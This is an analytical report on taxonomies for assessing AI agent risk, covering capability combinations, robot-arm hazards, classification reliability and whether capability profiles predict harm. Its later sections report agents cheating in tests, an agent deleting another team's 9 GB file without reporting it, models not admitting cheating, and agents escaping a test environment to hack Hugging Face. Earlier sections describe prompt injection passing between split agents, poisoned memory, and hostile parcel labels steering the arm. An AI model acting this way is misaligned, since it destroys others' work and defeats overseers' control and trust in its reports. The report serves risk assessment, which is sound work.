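Suppose an assistant behaves unsafely in 5% of tests with neither web search nor email, 10% with only search, 10% with only email, and 40% with both. The formula attributes 40 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 25 percentage points to the combination. The other 15 points are the 5% baseline plus 5 points for each tool. Kumar and colleagues came closest to this design when they tested tools and long inputs separately, but their full agent also differed from the chatbot in other ways.

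The experiments give organisations a good reason to retest a system whenever they add a tool. When a plain chatbot gains web search, its six conversation risks stay unchanged on the ARC form. But if the tool makes the model more likely to produce offensive or dangerous content, their old likelihood scores are too low. A developer should score them again, preferably after running the same harmful requests with and without the tool.

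### Harms without an attacker

The trifecta and the Rule of Two address prompt injection, so they don't cover many other harms. Meta lists agents' mistakes, made-up facts and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

Meta gives the example of an internal coding agent that can change some live systems with little human intervention. The agent satisfies the Rule of Two because it reads only material from trusted authors, but that restriction would not prevent an accident like the Replit deletion, which happened without an attacker.

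It makes sense to use these rules alongside a register of single risks. ARC's register already covers accidental deletion, and the combination rules add a check for data theft that ARC lacks. An organisation can cover risks from other combinations, such as duplicate payments, with its own short list of pairs.

Hugo Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, objects to both kinds of list. He argues that harm often emerges from interactions between AI systems, companies, users and regulations, even when no single part is at fault, so a longer list would still miss it. He wants regulators to map these interactions, simulate the effects of new rules, and revise the rules as they learn.

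Paz is right that a reviewer who looks only at the software will miss some causes of harm. For example, a manager who rewards staff for clearing approvals quickly can make the approval step worthless. But his paper is conceptual and offers no data showing that his approach would work better. A company deciding this week whether to connect an agent to its payment system also needs something quicker than a simulation. The list of pairs is a reasonable start, and the company can add to it after incidents.

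### Splitting capabilities between agents

A developer can also divide the work among several agents, which satisfies a combination rule but leaves the risk in place. One agent reads messages from strangers, another searches private files, and a third sends email. Each has only one or two of Meta's properties, but a malicious instruction can pass from the first to the second, and the stolen data can pass to the third. Paz warns more generally that companies may break up high-risk systems to stay below regulatory thresholds.

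ARC's combined profile for systems with several agents is a good answer to this, because a company that applies the Rule of Two to that profile gains nothing by dividing the work among agents. A design that really separates the agents can still deserve credit. For example, suppose the agent that reads strangers' messages can pass on only an order number, and ordinary software rejects anything else. An attacker could still send a false number, but not a paragraph of instructions, to the next agent.

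Memory allows the same kind of split over time. The Rule of Two applies to one session, but an agent might save a malicious instruction on Monday and read it on Tuesday, when it has access to private files. Developers should therefore treat saved notes as untrusted if any of the content came from outside.

Combined capabilities are hardest to assess when a chain of agents belongs to different companies. A supplier's agent might send messages to a customer's agent, which can search the customer's files and reply. Neither company can see the capability profile of the other's agent, so neither can work out what the two agents can do together. The customer can protect itself by treating everything from the supplier's agent as untrusted and by having a person approve any reply that contains private data.

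## Whether a taxonomy can take in new abilities such as hardware control

Checking capabilities one at a time or in pairs finds only the risks of capabilities on the list. The ARC Framework has no entry for controlling physical equipment, although language models can now direct robots. An *embodied system* is an AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through hardware such as a robot arm, vehicle or drone. A company that installs one must either fit it into a list written for software or change the list.

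### Four ways to extend a taxonomy

| Change | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Add a subcategory | A bank splits business transactions into share trading and bond trading | The existing risks still apply, and each subcategory can have more |
| Add a capability | A manufacturer adds physical equipment control | The company has to write a definition, risks and controls |
| Add a category | A logistics company puts driving, lifting and flying in a new physical category | One rule can cover every capability in the category |
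| Change the hazards | A hospital adds injury to bystanders | Reviewers may have to look again at every system |

Changing the list of hazards can create the most work, because a hazard added for hardware control may also apply to systems without it. Once the list includes injury to bystanders, for example, reviewers also have to consider it for an agent that orders cleaning chemicals, since the agent could injure someone by ordering the wrong product.

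GovTech Singapore advises organisations to keep all the existing capabilities, even those that seem irrelevant, because a future team may need them. It suggests adding entries in three situations:

- **Regulators treat two activities differently.** A hospital may need to separate talking to patients from supporting clinical decisions.
- **Two activities have different risks.** A bank may need to separate trading in shares, bonds and currencies.
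- **An industry has operations of its own.** A manufacturer may need entries for "physical equipment control" or "sensor data processing".

The advice is sensible but leaves the organisation to do most of the work. GovTech Singapore names physical equipment control without defining it or listing its risks. It also calls such additions subcategories but doesn't say which of the twelve capabilities physical equipment control would belong to.

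### How ARC's own list has changed

GovTech Singapore has revised its list twice, and both revisions made it shorter:

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Reasoning and problem-solving, planning, delegation, tool use | Planning, delegation, tool use | The same three |
| Interaction | Conversation, multimodal understanding and generation, official communication, business transactions, internet and search access, computer use, other programmatic interfaces | The same seven | Six, because multimodal understanding and generation now includes conversation |
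| Operational | Agent communication, code execution, file and data management, system management | Code execution, file and data management, system management | The same three |
| **Total** | **15** | **13** | **12** |

The change from 13 capabilities to 12 had started by December. The main text of Khoo and colleagues' paper describes 13, but the register in its appendix lists 12.

Now that reasoning has been dropped, any risk that a team scored under it in an older assessment has no place on the new form. Communication between agents is now part of the system's architecture, which falls under design, so every system's form includes the risks of such communication, even if the system has only one agent.

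Merging the conversation and multimodal entries loses information, because the combined entry doesn't show whether a system handles images. A team can easily convert an old form to the new list by replacing either old entry with the combined one, but it can't convert a new form back. If attackers started hiding instructions in photographs, a company could find every system that accepts photographs from the August 2025 forms, but not from the current ones.

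The taxonomy used in the Agentic Fact Checker's assessment doesn't match any of these three versions. An organisation should therefore record the taxonomy version on each form and publish a table showing where every old entry went.

Neither of these revisions added a capability, so they show that the list can change but not that it can take in a new ability.

### A robot arm in a warehouse

Suppose a company has a robot arm beside a conveyor belt. A worker types "pack order 1182, heavy items first". A language model processes images from a camera above the bins, plans the packing sequence, and calls tools to move the arm and open or close its gripper. The arm's controller, a separate computer, turns each call into signals for the motors. Other workers walk up to the bins to refill them.

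On the current ARC form, this system has four capabilities: planning, tool use, multimodal understanding and generation, and other programmatic interfaces. The printed register lists 18 baseline risks and 10 capability-specific risks for it, 28 in total. The Researcher, which can only search the web and write reports, has the same total.

"Other programmatic interfaces" accounts for only one of those risks, that the agent uses an unfamiliar interface incorrectly. The matching control seems to be good documentation of the interface. The printed register lists this control, like others, one entry too early.

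Documentation might stop the model from confusing centimetres with inches, but the arm can also hurt someone when the model uses the interface correctly. If the model sends a valid command to move the arm to bin 4 while a worker is reaching into it, the arm could hit the worker without any interface error to record.

Two other parts of ARC do help. One of its planning risks is a plan that overlooks safety, and the controls for that risk include stress tests before deployment. The three failure modes also apply to a robot unchanged: the model can misjudge a scene, an outsider can manipulate the model, or the gripper can break.

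The hazards fit less well. Khoo and colleagues list nine, and the closest is "compromise user safety", which includes actions that cause physical harm. The worker at bin 4 isn't a user of the system and may not know that a language model controls the arm. A careful assessor would still count the injury, since GovTech Singapore's impact scale refers to harm to "people", but a less careful one could reasonably leave it out because the system's only user is safe at a keyboard.

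Many of ARC's controls also depend on someone being able to undo a mistake, such as by restoring a deleted file from an old version. A system that controls hardware can cause harm that no one can undo, such as crushing a person's hand.

### Writing the new entry

A company could define *physical equipment control* as the ability to start, stop, move or change the settings of physical equipment, whether through an API, a screen or another system.

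The definition of hardware control depends on an action's effect, like ARC's definition of business transactions. An agent would therefore have this capability if it could click "start" on a control panel or change a database record that sets a conveyor moving. The definition includes systems that need human approval, because a person who approves an order can't know whether a colleague's hand will be in the machine's way ten seconds later.

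Hardware control fits best in the operational category, since a single robotic arm doesn't justify a new category. Sensor data processing should be a separate entry, because a system that only reads a thermometer can't strike a person.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, survey the risks of such systems, and their examples help to fill in the entry. They describe a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't understand that the glass will fall. They also cite research in which attackers got past the safeguards of commercially available robots, and they warn that an attacker could design a visual scene to trigger a dangerous movement. The warehouse entry might look like this:

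| Failure mode | Risk | Hazard | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The arm moves into a space where someone is working | Injury to a worker or bystander | A separate safety system that stops the arm, with limits on speed and force |
| Agent error | The model puts a heavy item where it can fall | Injury, damaged goods | Weight limits, approved places to put items, and tests with awkward objects |
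| Outside manipulation | Text on a parcel tells the model to swing the arm | Injury, sabotage | Limits on movement that the model can't change, and tests with hostile labels |
| Tool breakdown | The camera freezes, or the gripper loses power | Injury, damaged goods | A stop when the camera signal is lost, a gripper that holds its load without power, and regular inspection |

The camera is also a hazard because it films workers who may not have consented. Perlo and colleagues note that mobile robots can collect much more data than fixed cameras, and that some commercial robots have disclosed confidential information in response to simple prompts. The company should record these risks under sensor data processing.

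Some of ARC's existing controls can be adapted for the arm. One cardinal control requires that a person be able to immediately interrupt an agent that is using a computer. Another sets minimum and maximum limits on an agent's changes to a system's resources. For the arm, these would become an emergency stop and limits on speed, force and reach.

### Using robot safety standards

For the rest, the company can draw on ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, which covers stop functions, safe speeds and the layout of the area around a robot. The 2025 edition incorporates an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a space with people. The standard also requires an assessment of the whole installation, because an arm holding a knife requires different safeguards than the same arm with a soft gripper.

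One method in the standard is to keep enough distance for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the distance is:

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + arm's speed × reaction time + braking distance + safety margin

ISO/TS 15066 assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second unless the system measures their actual speed. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.4 seconds to stop, during which it travels another 0.2 metres. If a laser scanner detects the person and the system reacts within 0.1 seconds, the distance before the margin is:

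1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

If the language model had to notice the person in a camera image, and took 2 seconds to do so, the distance would be:

1.6 × 2.4 + 1 × 2 + 0.2 = 6.04 metres

Few companies could leave six metres of empty floor around each packing station, so the safety system has to detect people and stop the arm without waiting for the model. Telling the model in its prompt to watch out for people would be a poor substitute, even if the model always followed the instruction.

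The standards have limits too. The Singapore Standards Council and ASTM International's *White Paper on Embodied AI* says that traditional industrial robots mostly follow programmed movements in structured surroundings, while newer systems adapt to changing conditions. An engineer can test every movement of a robot that repeats the same ten, but not every movement that a language model might command. It is easier to limit the area in which the robot's arm can move, whatever commands the model sends, and test those limits.

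*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that linking AI decisions to physical actions creates risks beyond those of ordinary AI or conventional machines. The warehouse needs expertise in both robotics and AI security, because a robot engineer may not think about hostile text on a parcel, and an AI security specialist may not know what a gripper does in a power cut.

### Scoring the risk of injury

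A collision with the arm could cause irreversible physical harm, which is a 5 on ARC's impact scale. The likelihood depends on the warehouse. If workers refill the bins all day, an assessor might reasonably score it 3 or 4, which would make the risk relevant under any of GovTech Singapore's sample thresholds.

Suppose instead that workers approach the arm only once a month, so the assessor chooses 2. The moderate threshold would then exclude the risk of a permanent injury, so a company that uses this threshold should add an exception for severe risks before it connects the arm.

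Good evidence for the likelihood score is harder to find. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. That is a reason for caution, but a faster pace of work or a larger number of robots could also explain the rise. A company would learn more from its own records of near misses, such as the times the safety system stopped the arm because someone was too close.

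### Schemes that already include the physical world

CAISI's taxonomy of tools already covers the arm, under "physical extensions". NIST's other examples of this type are laboratory tools in a factory setting and a robot in an open environment.

A developer who used this taxonomy would therefore record that the system acts on physical things. But the same entry covers an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence and a robot walking through a shopping centre. CAISI's second table, which sorts agents by their permissions and surroundings, would separate the two better if it included them, but all its examples are software. Participants in CAISI's workshop also suggested asking whether an action is reversible and whether its effects persist. Both questions apply well to the arm and would be useful additions to an ARC form.

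The OECD's scales for manipulation of objects and for robotic intelligence measure tested ability. If the company rated its own arm on these scales, the ratings could help with the likelihood score, because a robot that handles soft or slippery objects badly will drop more of them. The ratings can't show whether the arm is allowed to move while people are nearby.

For vehicles, the best-known scheme is the SAE levels of driving automation, from the engineering association SAE International:

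| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary help |
| 1 | The person, with help with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The person, who supervises while the car handles both steering and speed |
| 3 | The car in certain conditions, but the person must take over when asked |
| 4 | The car in certain conditions, with no need for the person to take over |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive |

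These levels measure autonomy, so they are a poor guide to how much harm a vehicle can do. A slow level 4 campus shuttle is probably less dangerous than a level 2 car on a motorway with an inattentive driver. SAE's concept of an *operational design domain* is more useful for the warehouse. It means the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The arm's domain might be limited to items under five kilograms, in good light, with nobody inside a marked area. The ARC form could record this domain beside the new capability, and any change to the domain would require new scores.

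### Singapore's approach to physical systems

Singapore's national guidance on agents contains little about robots. IMDA defines agentic AI systems as software systems and mentions "controlling devices" only as one thing a tool can do. The guidance lists five kinds of harmful outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. A robot arm hitting someone could count as an erroneous action, the same category as booking an appointment for the wrong date.

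Some of IMDA's general advice still applies to the arm, such as considering whether an action is reversible and preferring limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt. But the advice does not cover stopping distances or people who work near a machine.

Singapore is instead handling physical systems through trials and sector-specific laws. JTC's *Singapore Government and 8 industry leaders to research test and deploy physical* announces a testbed in Punggol Digital District, due to open in 2026, where robots from several operators will deliver food and parcels, clean, and patrol in a shared public area. According to EDB's *Singapore grows AI ecosystem for real world deployment*, the robots operate under an exemption from the Active Mobility Act, so the legal basis is transport law. They must also meet safety standards and stay within defined operating limits, according to Smart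 Cities World's *Singapore to test physical AI in Punggol Digital District*.

*AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026) reports that humanoid robots will take on dangerous and routine tasks alongside officers of the Home Team, Singapore's police, civil defence and related services. The government is also reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

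Relying on existing law for each field makes sense for a delivery robot, because transport officials know more about pavements than an AI team does. Speakers at a Singapore summit covered by MLex (2026) compared the safety problems of embodied AI to those of aviation and industry, and favoured continuous testing over a single certificate. But an organisation still needs a way to notice when one of its AI systems becomes a machine-safety problem. An entry on the ARC form could flag such a system and refer it to the company's safety engineers, without replacing the robot standards.

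Perlo and colleagues give a reason to keep the entry short. They warn that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways. They also call "embodied AI" partly a marketing term for developments in robotics, a field that has studied safety for decades. If a company wrote a second set of stopping rules into its AI register, it could soon contradict the first.

### Local additions and shared lists

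An open list's main advantage is that a company can add what it needs without waiting for GovTech Singapore, but its main drawback is that others may not understand the additions. Suppose three government agencies each connect a language model to a robot. One adds "physical equipment control" to its list, another adds "robotics", and the third files the capability under "other programmatic interfaces". A minister couldn't tell from the three registers how many AI systems can move machinery, even though each agency followed the framework.

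Keeping the baseline list intact solves part of this problem, because agencies can still compare the twelve original capabilities. If an agency adds a subcategory whose systems all fall under an existing capability, the others can compare those systems under that capability. A capability that fits under none of the twelve needs a central definition. GovTech Singapore already uses physical equipment control as an example, so it could publish an optional definition, with a fixed name and a starting set of risks, for organisations with robots to adopt.

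A fixed list makes comparison much easier. SAE International has revised its document on driving automation several times since 2014 but kept the same six levels, so "level 3" means roughly the same thing to a regulator in Germany and an insurer in Japan. But the levels only classify vehicles by how much of the driving is automated. A general list of what AI systems can do would go out of date much faster if nobody could add to it.

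The harder problem is that a list grows only after someone notices a new ability, and an entry that begins with "other" makes them less likely to notice. The developer of the warehouse system sees that the arm has a programmatic interface and ticks the "other" box. The central team then can't tell from the form that this system differs from one that fetches bug reports.

An organisation can also gain new tools faster than it can adapt the framework. GovTech Singapore expects adaptation to take 6 to 12 months, while a developer can connect a new tool in an afternoon. GovTech recommends including a new kind of use among the pilot systems, which would help if the arm arrived during the pilot. IMDA recommends a review whenever an agent's tools or the setting in which it works change. This would catch the arm if it were added later, provided that reviewers ask what the new tool can do and not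 just whether the form has a box for it.

Two additions to the form would take little effort. One is a plain question: "Can this system move, heat, lock or switch anything in the physical world?" The other is a blank line where developers name whatever they have put under other programmatic interfaces. Someone on the central team could read those lines once a month, and would probably notice an answer such as "robot arm" before the register had an entry for it.

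## Whether people classify consistently and whether the classes predict harm

A taxonomy can cover every ability and still lack reliability or predictive value. It lacks *reliability* if two people who classify the same system give it different profiles. It lacks *predictive value* if systems with riskier profiles cause no more harm than the others. A taxonomy can have one quality without the other. For example, people would agree on how to sort systems by the first letter of their names, but the resulting classes wouldn't predict harm.

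### Labelling 177,436 tools

At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tested how consistently people apply CAISI's division of tools into perception, reasoning and action. The study covers public tools that developers published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) between November 2024 and February 2026. It had four main steps:

1. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers.
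2. After removing duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred, and entries without clearly defined tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, labelled every tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also labelled each server as narrow, such as a connection to one company's data, or general-purpose, such as a web browser.
4. Fourteen people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning labelled random samples without seeing the model's answers. Eight of them labelled tools and six labelled servers.

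The people agreed with the model on 81% of the tools when choosing between perception, reasoning and action. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers also report a *kappa*, which corrects for it. Stein used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The model labelled 51% of the tools as perception, 13% as reasoning and 36% as action. Two raters who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 41% of the tools (0.51² + 0.13² + 0.36²). With 81% observed agreement, kappa is roughly (0.81 − 0.41) ÷ (1 − 0.41) = 0.68, close to the 0.7 that Stein reports.

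Other labels did less well:

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Tool: narrower type, where the broad label matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Tool: field of work | 74% | 0.57 |
| Server: field of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Server: how independently it can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |
| Server: narrow or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

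In the last row, raters agreed with the model less often than they would have by answering "narrow" every time. The model classified only about 21% of servers as general-purpose, so that answer would have matched it about 79% of the time. The definition is probably the problem, because tools can be more or less general and the raters had to choose one of two labels.

Stein's paper is also unclear about what the kappas compare, describing them in one place as agreement among the human raters and in another as agreement with the model. The difference matters because a company that relies on its developers' forms needs to know how well people agree with one another.

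### How far this supports a list like ARC's

ARC's twelve capabilities are more comparable to CAISI's eleven narrower types than to the three broad classes. People and the model agreed on the broad class for 81% of tools, and on the type for 85% of those, so they gave the same full classification to only about 69% of tools.

A capability profile also combines many judgements. If two reviewers agreed 95% of the time on each of ARC's twelve capabilities, and their disagreements were independent, they would produce identical profiles for only 54% of systems.

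An organisation can find its own weak entries by having two people classify the same systems separately. It should work out the agreement for each capability, because a rare one can look reliable when it isn't. Suppose two reviewers check 50 systems for official communication:

- Both tick it for 2 systems.
- Each ticks it for 2 more that the other leaves blank.
- Both leave it blank for the other 44.

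The reviewers agreed on 46 of the 50 systems, or 92%, but the kappa is only 0.46. Of the six systems that at least one reviewer thought could speak for the organisation, they agreed on two. The organisation should rewrite its definition of that capability before turning to the other eleven.

### What the download counts can show

Stein also used the labels to track what developers install. Download counts were available for 3,854 of the servers, which contained 42,498 tools. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

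The number of servers with payment tools also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files.

These figures are good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things. They are much weaker evidence of what agents actually do:

- **A download is an installation.** Someone can install an email server and never let an agent send a message.
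- **Every tool on a server gets equal credit.** If a server has nine tools for reading and one for deleting, Stein counts each installation as nine perception uses and one action use, even if the agent only ever deletes.
- **Many tools are missing.** The counts leave out companies' private tools, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude's chat app.
- **Developers are overrepresented.** Software and other IT tools make up 90% of the downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery. Stein thinks the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

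Downloads also don't show whether a person approves each action or whether anything went wrong. Stein says the study doesn't measure risks directly.

The rise of action tools also makes the three-way division less useful. Most of what developers install falls under the action label, so a risk team can't use it to decide where to look first. Stein suggests dividing actions further, perhaps by how long their effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much they matter. Each new division would need its own check, because the raters did so badly on "general-purpose".

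### People find autonomy hardest to judge

An older CSET experiment, *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), compared four frameworks for classifying whole systems. It recruited 361 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. They read short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, and made 1,831 classifications using the frameworks.

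One framework was a draft of the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, cut down to nine questions on topics such as the industry, the users, the data and the system's autonomy. Aiken counted an answer as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same option. By that fairly lenient standard, people were consistent on 51% of the combinations of question and system. They did well on questions about the industry and the system's impact, but badly on the technical ones. For three of the seven systems, their answers about the structure of the data were no better than random.

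People had the most trouble classifying autonomy. They were consistent about only one of the seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions, and 76% of them rated its autonomy "medium" when the experts had rated it "low".

The OECD published the finished framework in 2022 and calls it a "user-friendly tool". Aiken's results suggest that this is optimistic, at least for the draft and for members of the public.

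The other three frameworks asked only about autonomy and impact, and their wording made a difference. The version that did best described autonomy by what a system does without a person:

- **Perception:** it flags information, and a person evaluates it, decides and acts.
- **Decision:** it makes a prediction or recommendation, and a person acts on it.
- **Action:** it does all of this itself.

People classified systems more consistently with this version than with one that offered high, medium, low and no autonomy. This version also had shorter definitions, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. Even with this version, people were consistent about the autonomy of only two of eight systems.

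These results are encouraging for capability taxonomies because they favour concrete questions, such as "Can it send a payment?", over ratings, such as "How autonomous is it?" But ARC's definition of official communication includes the absence of human review, so applying it partly depends on the judgement that Aiken's participants found hardest.

Developers should do better than the participants because they know their own systems, but they can still benefit from two of Aiken's findings. Classifications were more consistent when people had a one-page summary of the options beside them, and varied more when the description didn't include a specific use. An organisation could easily add a summary and a field for the specific use to its form.

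### Do riskier profiles lead to more harm?

Khoo and colleagues, who designed ARC, haven't tested whether its classes predict harm. They leave validating the framework's risks and controls to future work. In the later pilot of their ARCvisor tool, staff were asked whether it was usable and accurate, not whether the systems it rated as riskier went on to cause more harm.

In a simple version of the missing test, an organisation would save each system's profile at launch, record every incident for a year, and compare incidents per thousand tasks across profiles. It would need to count tasks because a safe agent that runs often can have more incidents than a dangerous one that rarely runs.

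The comparison would also have to account for the controls on each system. Suppose a company requires approval for every deletion but lets its chatbots run unchecked. The agents that can delete data may then have fewer incidents than the chatbots, and an analyst who ignored the approval requirement would conclude that deleting data is safe. The organisation could avoid this by comparing systems with similar controls, or by counting the harmful actions that reviewers blocked as well as those that got through.

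Public reports of incidents can't replace such a test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 622 of them (17%) as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 73 as unauthorised communication. It rated 121 as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical.

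Some of these labels imply a capability, since an agent can't destroy files without a way to change them. But the collection sorts incidents by what the agent did wrong, not by everything it was able to do. It also omits agents that could have deleted something and didn't, so nobody can use it to estimate how much the capability adds to the risk. Nobody has verified the reports, and programmers are probably overrepresented on those sites, which would make coding agents look worse than other kinds.

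To make such a collection useful for testing ARC, someone would have to add each agent's capability profile and estimate how many similar agents were in use. Even adding the profiles would be difficult, because users who report a problem such as a lost folder rarely list the agent's other tools.

### The same profile with very different behaviour

There is stronger evidence that something outside the profile matters a great deal. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. One test measures *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete a task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

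Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Together with figures from Gray Swan's own site, they show a huge range:

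| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose a company moved its storage-cleaning agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash and kept the same tools and permissions. The ARC list wouldn't change, but on Gray Swan's scenarios the replacement model cheats almost eight times as often. Both models come from Google, so the developer's name isn't a good substitute for a test either.

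The percentages measure cheating rather than harm, and some cheating does little damage. They also don't measure how often an agent would cheat in a particular company's work. But the gap between the best and worst models is so wide that a risk assessment should take it into account.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller range in July 2026, when it looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often (7.8%). These are probably underestimates because the model the institute used to find cheating may have missed some. The two sets of tests used different tasks and models, so their percentages aren't directly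 comparable.

The institute attributed much of the cheating to how developers train their models, not just to how able the models are. A company therefore can't predict cheating from tested ability alone. It also can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because the models didn't always admit it.

A capability profile is still useful here because an agent's capabilities limit how much harm it can do, however often it behaves badly. An agent that can only read public documents may produce terrible reports if it cheats in half its runs, but it can't empty a bank account.

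That protection depends on the permissions working. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. A form that listed only the tools the agents were supposed to have would have missed what they could actually do. For agents with strong hacking skills, a reviewer has to ask whether each restriction exists and how hard it would be to get around.

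An organisation could record the model's exact version on the ARC form, next to its results on a test of this kind. It would get better evidence by testing its own agent before launch in a few situations where a harmful shortcut is available, such as a full disk that holds someone else's files.

### Designing systems to fit the categories

Even a reliable and predictive taxonomy could stop working once companies have a reason to manipulate it. Paz argues that classification changes the systems it is meant to describe, because developers learn to build for the category instead of for safety. A company might split up a high-risk system, rename it, or move the risky work to a customer or supplier. Paz adds that companies keep changing systems after classification. A model that is low-risk by itself can become part of a larger process that makes important decisions.

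The argument is plausible, but it isn't backed by data on how often companies do this. Gaming the taxonomy is harmful when a company deletes an ability from the form but leaves it in the system. If the company instead removes its agent's payment tool to avoid the extra controls, the agent can no longer pay a forged invoice, and the taxonomy has reduced the risk as intended.

A developer could easily keep ARC's official communication off the form by adding an approval button that employees click without reading. General-purpose tools offer another way to avoid a category. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download both necessary files and malware. A developer could replace the cryptocurrency tool with a browser and tick only "computer use".

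In Khoo and colleagues' process, a central team audits what developers declare, which partly protects against wrong declarations. The audit would catch much more if the team tested the declarations instead of just reading the form. For example, the team could ask the agent to make a one-dollar payment through the browser, or check how many seconds employees spend on each approval.

Changes after classification are easier to deal with, because an organisation can update a system's profile whenever its tools change. Khoo and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the risk register but don't describe a trigger for reviewing an individual system. A simple trigger would be any difference between the system's current tools and the list saved at its last review, which software could check every night. If a coding assistant gained an email tool on Tuesday, the central team would know by Wednesday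 morning.

The software should also compare the tools' versions and descriptions, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name. Stein's data can't show how often this happens, since the study recorded each server's tools only once.

Nightly checks won't be enough for agents that make their own tools. The share of newly published MCP servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still publish those servers, but Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them. An agent could write a tool, use it, and delete it before the nightly check. Permissions are therefore a better basis than that day's list of tools for profiling any agent that can run code.
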